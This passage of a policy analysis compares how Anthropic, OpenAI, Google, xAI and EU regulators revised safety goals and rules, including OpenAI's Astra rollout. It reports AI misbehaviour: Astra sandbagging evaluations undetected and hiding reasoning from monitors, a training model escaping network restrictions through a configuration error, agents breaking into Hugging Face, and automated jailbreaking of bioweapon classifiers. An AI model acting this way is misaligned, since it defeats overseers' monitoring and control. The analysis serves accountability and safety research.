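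Anthropic did not change the metric here. In the opening summary of the February goal, it had said it would "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals based on" the report, but the detailed text allowed it to set none. Anthropic could therefore hardly fail to meet the second part of the goal. The new goal on the pace of AI development has the same structure, since Anthropic can meet it either by publishing a proposal or by explaining why it decided not to.

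### The red-teaming goal

Anthropic runs bug bounty programmes that pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. In February it set a goal of building an internal method that would find them at least as well as all the participants combined. It specified in advance that the test would be a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties.

Anthropic compared an automated system with human participants in bounties it had run between 20 April and 11 September. Both the system and the participants tried to get past the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Eight questions and three generations of classifier gave 24 combinations, and the system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic dated the goal's completion to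 6 October, 87 days early.

This is the strongest result in the archive, because Anthropic fixed the test before it had the results and passed by a wide margin. But the goal covered classifiers "focused on chemical and biological weapons", and the published result covers only biological ones. Beating the best submission on each question also doesn't show that the system beats the participants collectively, because hundreds of people may find many different jailbreaks where the system finds one very good one. The 24 pairs reuse the same eight questions, so they are weaker evidence than 24 separate trials would be.

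The February test did not mention pairs or best submissions. Anthropic must have chosen that comparison later, and it has not said when. The result was so one-sided that a different reasonable choice probably would not have reversed the verdict on biological weapons. The company plans to publish a fuller account, which could settle whether the system's findings were as varied as the participants'.

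### Two ways of counting

Anthropic had closed seven of the twelve goals by 19 October, counting the launch of the moonshot projects and the two projects themselves as three goals. The totals depend on whether one uses Anthropic's published statuses or compares its account of the work with each goal's original wording and date.

| Basis | Met | Probably met, with a doubt | Not met | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
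| Published status | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Original wording and date | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The two goals not met are the secure environment, which missed its first deadline, and the Constitution. The launch of the moonshot projects is the only clear success on the stricter count, and even that ignores a possible delay of one day. The other four each have one main doubt:

- For provable inference, Anthropic relaxed the standard of proof.
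- For data retention, it set no new goal, although its summary had promised one.
- For red-teaming, it reported no result on chemical weapons.
- For the policy proposals, due on 1 July, it said only that by 8 July it considered its Advanced AI Framework to fulfil the goal. It did not say when it had published the framework.

If the retired goal is excluded, Anthropic completed six of six goals (100%). If it is included and the goals are judged by their original wording, the rate is between one of seven (14%) and five of seven (71%), depending on whether all doubtful cases are counted against the company or in its favour. Anthropic has not claimed any of these rates in its log. The figures cover only seven goals from one company, and reclassifying one goal changes the rate by 14 percentage points, so they cannot support a general estimate of how often developers miss their targets.

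Both counts also rely on Anthropic's own description of its work. Williams and Freund point out that the company sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the unredacted roadmap, so they can notice an overstated success more easily than the public can.

Anthropic's August risk report shows that an honest self-assessment can be wrong. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's blocking filters for biological weapons had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The company had overlooked those platforms in February when it rated the risk from its models as very low, and in August it raised the February rating to low. It deserves credit for correcting the rating, but the error had stood for about six months. Anthropic also redacted an entire incident described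 in a critique by its own model as among the most informative about alignment. By then the Trust had the power to request an outside review of the report but had not used it.

The next risk report, due by mid-February 2027 under the policy's schedule, will be another check on the October changes. Anthropic requires each report to discuss changes to the roadmap and "any cases where we failed to meet our goals", so it will have to decide whether the Constitution goal counts as a failure.

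## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from 2023 to its 2026 rewrite

OpenAI has revised its safety framework less often than Anthropic, but each revision has changed more. It published the first version in December 2023 and the second in April 2025. In August 2026 it announced that it would revise the framework again. By then its model Astra was close to the framework's highest danger level, and OpenAI had not yet specified in the framework what safeguards that level would require.

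### The 2023 ceiling

OpenAI's 2023 framework covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. The company planned to rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in every category. The medium ceiling on release described earlier applied to the score with safeguards, and a high or critical score in any one category was enough to block release. OpenAI could continue to develop a model only if its score with safeguards was high or below, although it could still work to make the model safer.

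OpenAI also described a hypothetical case that resembles what later happened with Astra. In it, staff forecast that a model in training will reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training the model until safeguards can keep its score at "high". If a suitable outside auditor exists, the auditor confirms this before training resumes.

Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, but the critical thresholds seemed too high to him. He also warned that it "relies upon honoring its spirit and not gaming the metrics".

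On 7 February 2025, OpenAI (2025) repeated the medium ceiling in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, then replaced the ceiling 67 days later.

### What changed in April 2025

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) loosened some rules and tightened others. In the table, a zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about.

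| Rule | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of four tracked categories | Outside the framework | Looser |
| Nuclear and radiological threats | Tracked, with four levels | A research category without levels | Looser |
| High in biology and chemistry | Helps people with basic training create a threat, or enables an expert to develop a new one | Helps people with basic training create a known threat | Harder to reach |
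| Critical in cybersecurity (first route) | Zero-day exploits "across all software projects" | Zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Easier to reach |
| Critical in AI research | Conducts AI research fully autonomously | Is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | Harder to reach |
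| Release of a High model | Only if it scores medium or below with safeguards | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Depends on judgement |
| Misaligned models used inside the company | Evidence of alignment needed at critical | Safeguards needed for large-scale internal use at High in cybersecurity | Stricter |

OpenAI listed 12 changes in a log and gave reasons for most of them. It said it was removing the terms "low" and "medium" because those levels "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". This is hard to reconcile with its February statement, in which "medium" was the limit for release. OpenAI did not say directly in the log that it had withdrawn that limit, so readers have to infer it from the new release rule and a separate entry on how the company tests safeguards.

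### Why persuasion left the framework

Under the 2023 rules, a model reached the high level in persuasion if its content was as effective as a "country-wide change agent". OpenAI was concerned that such a model could dramatically affect elections. A model at the critical level could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

In 2025, OpenAI introduced five criteria for tracking a risk: it had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of persuasion's dangers needed solutions from society. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three replacements for the persuasion category: rules on model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying,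 and investigations of misuse.

Removing persuasion can be defended as a correction, on the grounds that it had never fitted the framework well. OpenAI's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk was already about deaths, serious harm to many people and economic damage, and a manipulated election need not cause any of these. But the new criteria determine only whether persuasion fits OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and a manipulated election may still be serious enough to justify delaying a release. The replacement measures also have a different role, since a ban on political campaigning applies to users after release, whereas a high persuasion score could have prevented the release.

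Fortune (2025) reported that some members of the European Parliament had a similar concern about a draft EU code of practice, which made tests for disinformation voluntary. It also noted that a persuasive model is not necessarily dangerous. Researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that conversations with chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories.

OpenAI has since resumed assessing a related risk, but not as a tracked category of the Preparedness Framework. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to cover compliance with Californian and EU rules, includes "harmful manipulation". According to OpenAI, the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

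### From a score to a judgement

OpenAI called its old practice of repeating capability tests on a model with safeguards "flawed", and there are good reasons to agree. A model that refuses every test question gets a low score, even if a jailbreak the testers didn't try would restore its full ability. The test also doesn't measure protections outside the model, such as a monitoring team that bans an attacker's account.

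Under the 2025 rules, staff instead list the ways a release could lead to severe harm, match each one to safeguards, and choose a metric and a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the remaining risk is low enough, and the same people as in 2023 make the final decision.

This approach examines safeguards more thoroughly, but it has no fixed threshold, because OpenAI sets the required level of effectiveness for each release. OpenAI also describes the safeguards in the appendix as illustrations rather than a checklist. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised the new text for not stating how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, and concluded that it therefore "isn't much of a commitment". The review also found the treatment of internal misalignment much better than before.

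OpenAI made the change before it had a High model to release, but it expected one soon. In April 2025 it wrote that its systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm, and in June it announced preparations for models approaching the High level in biology. A company in that position has a legitimate reason to work out its safeguards, but also an incentive to remove a ceiling that might block its next products. Continuing to publish scores with and without safeguards would have helped outsiders judge between these explanations. OpenAI instead replaced its scorecard with reports on capabilities and safeguards, and did not commit to continuing the old scores.

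### The competitor clause

The second version also allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards in a risk category if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI's argument is that such a release would raise the danger to the world whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and can then make the change only if it:

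- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledges the change publicly;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune reported criticism of this clause. The clause risks a race to the bottom, in which each company relaxes its rules because another has. The third condition slows this race but does not stop it, because OpenAI could remove most of its safeguards and still be more protective than a rival with almost none. That leaves the first condition as the main limit, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

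The Safety Advisory Group also considers competitors when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, by weighing "the baseline risk from other deployments" by companies whose models have crossed the same thresholds. This does not require OpenAI to meet the clause's conditions or announce anything, so it could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's release without formally using the clause. OpenAI did not cite the clause in its August and September 2026 announcements about Astra.

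### Astra reaches the Critical level

OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical 25 days after first suspecting it. In July 2026, agents running on other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI was already tightening its controls when Astra's test results arrived. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security requirements.

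On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite already in progress.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, relying on the exploit benchmark and expert-led tests described earlier. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work.

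The safety results were mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted the models to attack surrounding systems, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. But Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI said that it had instructed Astra to do this, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often than Sol.

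### Astra under the 2023 and 2025 rules

Applying both sets of rules to these facts shows what OpenAI's 2025 revision changed.

| Decision | 2023 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is Astra without safeguards? | At least high; not clearly critical | Critical |
| Can development continue? | Yes, if the score with safeguards is high or below | Only once OpenAI has specified safeguards for the Critical level |
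| Can OpenAI release it? | Only if the score with safeguards is medium or below | Yes, if OpenAI judges that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Result on the published facts | No verdict, because the decisive score is missing | Release allowed, on OpenAI's judgement |

As the first row shows, the 2025 wording made it easier for Astra to receive the most serious rating, Critical. Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system fit the old description of High, which covered valuable exploits against hardened targets. They do not show that it could attack "all software projects", as the first route to the old Critical level required. Both versions also rate a model Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. Astra might have qualified that way, but OpenAI's summary of the evidence concentrates on finding and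 exploiting flaws.

The old rules may have been stricter than the new ones about the release decision. They would have required Astra to score no higher than medium with its safeguards on, which is the level of a tool that makes human attackers considerably more productive. OpenAI would have had to test the "worst known case", so a single known jailbreak that restored Astra's ability to attack hardened targets could have kept the score at high. The refusal rate of 91.5% does not show whether Astra would have passed, because OpenAI has not said how much useful help Astra gave in the 8.5% of requests it did not refuse, or how many of those answers other safeguards would have blocked. The capability results OpenAI published on 1 September do not show this either, because they reflect the access given through Daybreak Blue rather than the ordinary product.

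Limiting access to trusted users also complicates the comparison. OpenAI noted in 2023 that this could be an effective safeguard, but it did not explain how it would affect a score based on tests of the model. The version of Astra that trusted users receive is as capable as before. The 2025 rules count trusted access as a safeguard in its own right, which is a more sensible approach.

The main change was therefore to the rule for deciding whether to release a model. In 2023, a score above a published limit blocked release. In 2025, OpenAI's leaders could approve a model of any capability level if they were satisfied with its safeguards. The assessment also changed, from what a model could do with safeguards in place to how likely it was to cause severe harm. Astra may have been safe enough to release under either rule, but only the 2023 rule would have given outsiders a result to compare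 with a limit fixed in advance.

### The missing standard for Critical models

On paper, the 2025 framework was stricter about development than the 2023 version. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. But the appendix sets out controls only for High models, and OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. AI Lab Watch had pointed out in its review that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to such models.

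When Astra arrived, OpenAI paused a good deal of work but continued some of Astra's training and evaluation, which already met the new security requirements. On 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical, the company restarted its largest planned training run, which was for future versions of Astra.

Whether this complied with the halt rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. The rule does not require OpenAI to publish the standard or put it in the framework. By late August, the company had introduced detailed requirements for isolation, monitoring and alignment, which may have been the missing standard. It could also argue that the duty to halt did not apply until it had confirmed the rating. But OpenAI did not identify these requirements as the Critical standard when it announced the restart, so outsiders cannot compare its actions with a written rule.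 It also announced the update later than it had expected to, after it could no longer rule out a Critical model.

### Stricter practice outside the framework

OpenAI made several changes in the second half of 2026 that slowed its work or raised its expenses, which makes them hard to explain as avoidance. It paused reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it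 covers.

Soon afterwards, on 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get past OpenAI's network restrictions and reach the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The monitoring stayed well within its time limit, but the new network controls had failed to contain the model.

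OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It set a modest standard for them at first, calling them an "aspirational north star" in guidelines for reinforcement learning published on 29 September, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. The guidelines did not apply to models in use inside or outside the company.

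By November OpenAI had broadened its approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and relies more on alignment and system controls as models gain wider access. It also confirmed that it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Holding back a model is better evidence of caution than a promise, but OpenAI's explanation does not identify the standard that the model had yet to meet.

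One smaller change came close to parallel reporting. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment tests. It added the model's results on the new versions in an appendix and recorded the change in a dated log, so readers could see that the tests had changed after the release.

### Whether the rewrite has appeared

OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by late November 2026. At the end of September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI presented its 18 November post as an explanation of how it manages risk at each stage, although InfoQ described it as a new framework. The April 2025 thresholds therefore remain the latest published.

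In 2025, OpenAI required security controls and some rules on internal use for High models during development, but it required other safeguards at that stage only for Critical models. According to the November account, OpenAI now reviews frontier models before both internal and external deployment, and checks whether the protections at each stage are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access. These reviews cover more stages of a model's development and use, but OpenAI still judges how much safety is required, as it did under the 2025 rule.

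The role of the Safety Advisory Group is also less clear. In 2025 the group was responsible for assessing every release the framework covered. In November, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group. The wording may only reflect the larger number of internal decisions OpenAI now makes, many of which never came before the group. But if OpenAI uses the same wording for external releases in the new framework, it will make a required review optional.

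## Model releases in which the developer said the rule did not apply

In four disputed releases from 2025 and 2026, the developer kept its rule unchanged but said, or appeared to say, that the rule did not cover the model. The evidence for these cases is weaker than a change log would provide. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group that campaigns for stricter rules, compiled three of the four cases, and Gallagher summarises them in her essay. The developers' documents confirm most of her account, but some passages support the companies, and others show that she reports a few details imprecisely.

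### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. For such models, OpenAI's 2025 framework required "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to stop a model that deceives staff, sabotages research or tries to escape its controls.

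In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the wording of this clause was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

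The dispute is about how to read a table in which OpenAI lists, for each threshold, the dangerous ability, the risk it creates and the required safeguards.

- **The critics' reading.** The words "in conjunction with" appear only in the description of the risk. The requirement has no condition attached, so every High model needs the safeguards if OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale.
- **OpenAI's reading.** The description of the risk explains what the safeguards are for. The only risk listed there that comes from the model itself, and not from a malicious user, depends on long-range autonomy. A model without that ability therefore does not need them.

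Another part of the framework also links misalignment reports to long-range autonomy, which supports OpenAI. But the appendix cited in the clause supports the critics. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of several arguments OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards are good enough, and suggests tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously as evidence. OpenAI could therefore meet the requirement by proving that a model lacked autonomy, an option that would be largely unnecessary if such models were exempt.

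Under the critics' reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy or add safeguards against it, whereas under OpenAI's reading, it could release the model as long as it had not found that ability. OpenAI admitted that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as the public benchmark TerminalBench. In the same document, it treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. The same standard for autonomy would probably have required the safeguards.

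Tests of the model's autonomy had mixed results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But when the security firm Irregular ran CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks, the model solved none of the challenges.

OpenAI had been monitoring its internally deployed models for five months, though only after the fact. It conceded that this protection would not be adequate for the safeguards report its framework calls for. On the critics' reading, that concession means OpenAI missed the target.

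California's SB 53 required large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking that law. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). A spokesperson said internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model did not show long-range autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

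The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no ruling or penalty appears to have become public since. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that experts questioned the same safeguards again after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The break-in makes the risk the clause addresses look less remote, though it does not settle what the clause meant in February.

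OpenAI promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework. Until it publishes one, its reading does not count as a redefinition.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the "material increase"

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models use much more computing power on a problem. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the standard model released the previous November, had scored 31.1%.

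Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the version then in force, requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The framework gives no figure for "material". Google judges whether a change qualifies from its own evaluations, including automated benchmarks of reasoning and coding.

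Google gave more than one account of why it had published no new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that model's evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had also run further safety evaluations, which had confirmed the model was safe to release. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's corrected position was that it did not think the increase in capability technically triggered the framework's requirements, but it had run extra safety tests anyway and would share them shortly.

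The gap between 84.6% and 31.1% overstates the change, because it compares a mode that uses a lot of computing power with a standard model. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that a preview of Deep Think had already reached 45.1% in November, at 100 times the cost of Gemini 3 Pro. The update left 15.4% of the puzzles unsolved, down from 54.9% for that preview. That improvement is still hard to call immaterial under a rule that counts reasoning benchmarks as evidence.

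However, a big gain on puzzles does not mean that a model is more useful for making weapons. Google also sets its warning levels with a margin, to flag a danger before the next assessment is due, and could argue that this margin covered the update. To judge that argument, readers would need to know how close Gemini 3 Pro came to those levels and how the new version scored on the same tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), published with the update, covers only abilities such as mathematics, physics and chemistry. The previous generation had its own model card, a document that normally includes safety results (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 2025).

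It is also unclear whether Google applied the right half of the rule. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Google as saying that the new model's "upgraded core intelligence" had debuted in Deep Think the week before. This supports Gallagher's suspicion that the update ran on a new model, and is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's first answer. If Gemini 3.1 Pro was a "new frontier AI model", Google had to assess it before releasing it in any form, whatever the size of the improvement. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls it "the next iteration in the Gemini 3 series", which suggests that Google would treat it as a later version.

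If Google did run adequate tests before the release, it may have met the requirement in substance, because this part of the framework covers conducting assessments, not publishing them. The complaint would then be about disclosure. Google issued version 3.1 of the framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found that the update made it clearer when and how the company reassesses new versions of a model.

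### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's rule set a numerical limit, which leaves less room for interpretation. On 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) published a framework that made deployment conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. For example, a model might acknowledge a product fault when asked directly, then deny it when told to act as the manufacturer's spokesperson.

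Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a "MASK dishonesty rate" of 71.9 for a new coding model. The company calculated this as the fraction of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it, so the figure is a rate of lying. It is well over the limit of 50%.

This scoring method favors models with unstable beliefs. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, holds a consistent belief on 600 of them and contradicts that belief on 480. Its dishonesty rate is 48%, which passes, although it lied on 80% of the questions where it held a consistent belief. Under the same formula, Grok Code Fast 1 must have held consistent beliefs on at least 71.9% of the questions.

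Gallagher writes that xAI considered the threshold inapplicable because the model was designed for coding. But xAI did not mention the threshold in the card. It said the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because the model was intended for coding and unlikely to be widely used as a general assistant. Earlier in the same card, though, xAI had explained that it ran most of the same tests as for its main model, Grok 4, because people could use the model for general chat.

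xAI could have cited an exception in its framework, which said that for a particular "type of release", the benefits of deployment might outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. This exception makes the limit less absolute than it looks, and Gallagher does not mention it. However, xAI's example was a model with dangerous hacking abilities that it would release only to certain trusted parties, whereas it offered Grok Code Fast 1 through partners and an interface for businesses. xAI also did not weigh benefits against risks in the card.

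It is debatable whether the limit was worth keeping. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. If so, a coding model that fails the test may be no more dangerous than one that passes. But that would be a reason to replace the test for every model, and xAI had chosen it less than a week before. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, such as coding agents, than with chatbots.

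The later reported scores are just under the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue entry, gives a dishonesty rate of 0.47 for that model. Gallagher gives an "honesty rate" of 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. She probably means dishonesty, since she describes the figure as just below the threshold, and an honesty rate of 49% could put the model over it. On a test of 1,000 questions, random variation would be about three percentage points either way, so a score of 49% is weak evidence that a model's true rate is below 50%. Two scores close to the limit are also too few to show that a company trained or tested its models until they passed.

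xAI (2025) replaced the framework on 31 December with one under a new name, and xAI (2026) issued another version on 30 June. In both, a tendency to deceive users remains among the behaviours that the company evaluates.

### GPT-4.1 and the word "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that the model was "not frontier". OpenAI's framework, published the same month, lists "every frontier model" planned for external release among the deployments it covers. It gives the reasoning models o1 and o3 as examples but does not define "frontier". The framework lists incremental updates only if their capabilities increase unexpectedly, and OpenAI promises in it to publish results for "major deployments".

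OpenAI has a better argument here than in the GPT-5.3-Codex case. The framework's general test is whether a deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. If OpenAI had already found a more capable model to be below the High level, a weaker one would be unlikely to reach it. But a model that is weaker overall may still be stronger at a particular dangerous task, and outsiders had no results they could use to check. A page comparing GPT-4.1 with o1 on the relevant tests would have been enough to support the exemption.

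### Who could have ruled before release

| Release | Decisive words | Support for the developer in its own text | Who could rule before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | "in conjunction with" | Some, but in the description of the risk and not in the requirement | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | "material increase in performance" | Little; the term is undefined, but reasoning benchmarks count | Google |
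| Grok Code Fast 1 | "system deployment" | Little; there is an exception for types of release, which xAI did not cite | xAI |
| GPT-4.1 | "frontier model" | Considerable; the term is undefined and minor updates are usually outside the rule | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership |

In every case, only the company that wanted to release the model could decide what its rule meant. OpenAI at least says that its Safety Advisory Group has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. But the company's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without it. SB 53 gives California's attorney general a role after a release, but it took effect in January 2026, after GPT-4.1 and Grok Code Fast 1 had been released.

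The four cases look like avoidance when judged by timing and leniency. None of the developers appears to have published its interpretation of the rule before the release, and each interpretation made the release easier. The cases differ more on disclosure. OpenAI explained its view of the GPT-5.3-Codex clause in the system card, and xAI published a score that broke its own limit. Google published no safety results with the Deep Think update, so its critics had to rely on a puzzle benchmark and a spokesperson's replies.

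This difference also affects which cases become public. Critics can quote a bad score if a developer publishes it, but a developer that runs no test may attract no complaint. Calvin made this point about Deep Think, commenting that there are "really bad incentives" if companies that do nothing escape the scrutiny that others get for disclosing risks (quoted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*).

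Four cases chosen because they looked bad cannot show how often developers read their rules narrowly, or which developer does it most. Suppose companies face 40 unclear rules in a year and resolve half of them strictly. A group looking for violations would list only the 20 lenient decisions, so the list would not show that half the decisions were strict. OpenAI made both kinds of decision about GPT-5.3-Codex. The strict one was to rate the model High in cybersecurity without proof that the rating was warranted.

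Estimating the true rate would require a record of every such decision, including those that delayed a release or added safeguards. OpenAI may already have much of this record, because it promises in its framework to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. Employees, but not the public, can request a summary of the group's recommendations.

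## Regulators that changed dates, scope or counting rules

Public bodies also change the measure when a target is at risk. They usually publish the change in a legal text and state their reasons, so outsiders can compare the old and new rules more easily than they can learn how a company interprets its own framework. Three examples are a delay to the European Union's AI Act, a US amendment on reporting automated-vehicle crashes, and New York City's definition of a hiring algorithm. Of these, only the EU delay clearly prevented a missed deadline.

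### The delay to the EU's high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places many of its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include systems for listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) records that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

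The main reason was that technical standards were late. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that it meets the matching legal duties. Without those standards, it has to work out what the law's general requirements mean for its product, and it may get them wrong. Some member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. The legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise companies' costs too much. They said they wanted to make compliance easier without reducing the protection the Act was meant to provide.

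*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, sets out the arguments for and against the delay. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and estimated that it would save businesses €68 million to €204 million in administrative costs. Industry groups generally supported it. Campaign groups and members of the public who answered the Commission's consultation disputed the need for new dates, and the European consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay.

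Companies had a fair complaint, since they were not responsible for the missing standards and authorities, but the Commission's case for delay was incomplete. It carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments "technical in nature". That is an odd description of a delay of a year or more. Its estimate of savings also omits the harm that unsafe or biased systems might cause people in the meantime.

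Parliament and the member states made the timing more lenient than the Commission had proposed. Under the Commission's plan, the duties would have begun six months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available for the listed uses, and twelve months after for products, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible start dates. The final law fixes the start at those dates. If the Commission had confirmed in January 2027 that support was ready for the listed uses, its plan would have started the duties in July 2027, five months earlier than they will now begin. Fixed dates make it easier for companies to plan and prevent the Commission from influencing the start by deciding when support is ready.

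For some systems, the delay will last longer than 16 months. A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the duties begin can generally keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. For example, the provider of a recruitment tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 would have had to comply from the first sale under the old date, but can now keep selling that version in 2029 without complying.

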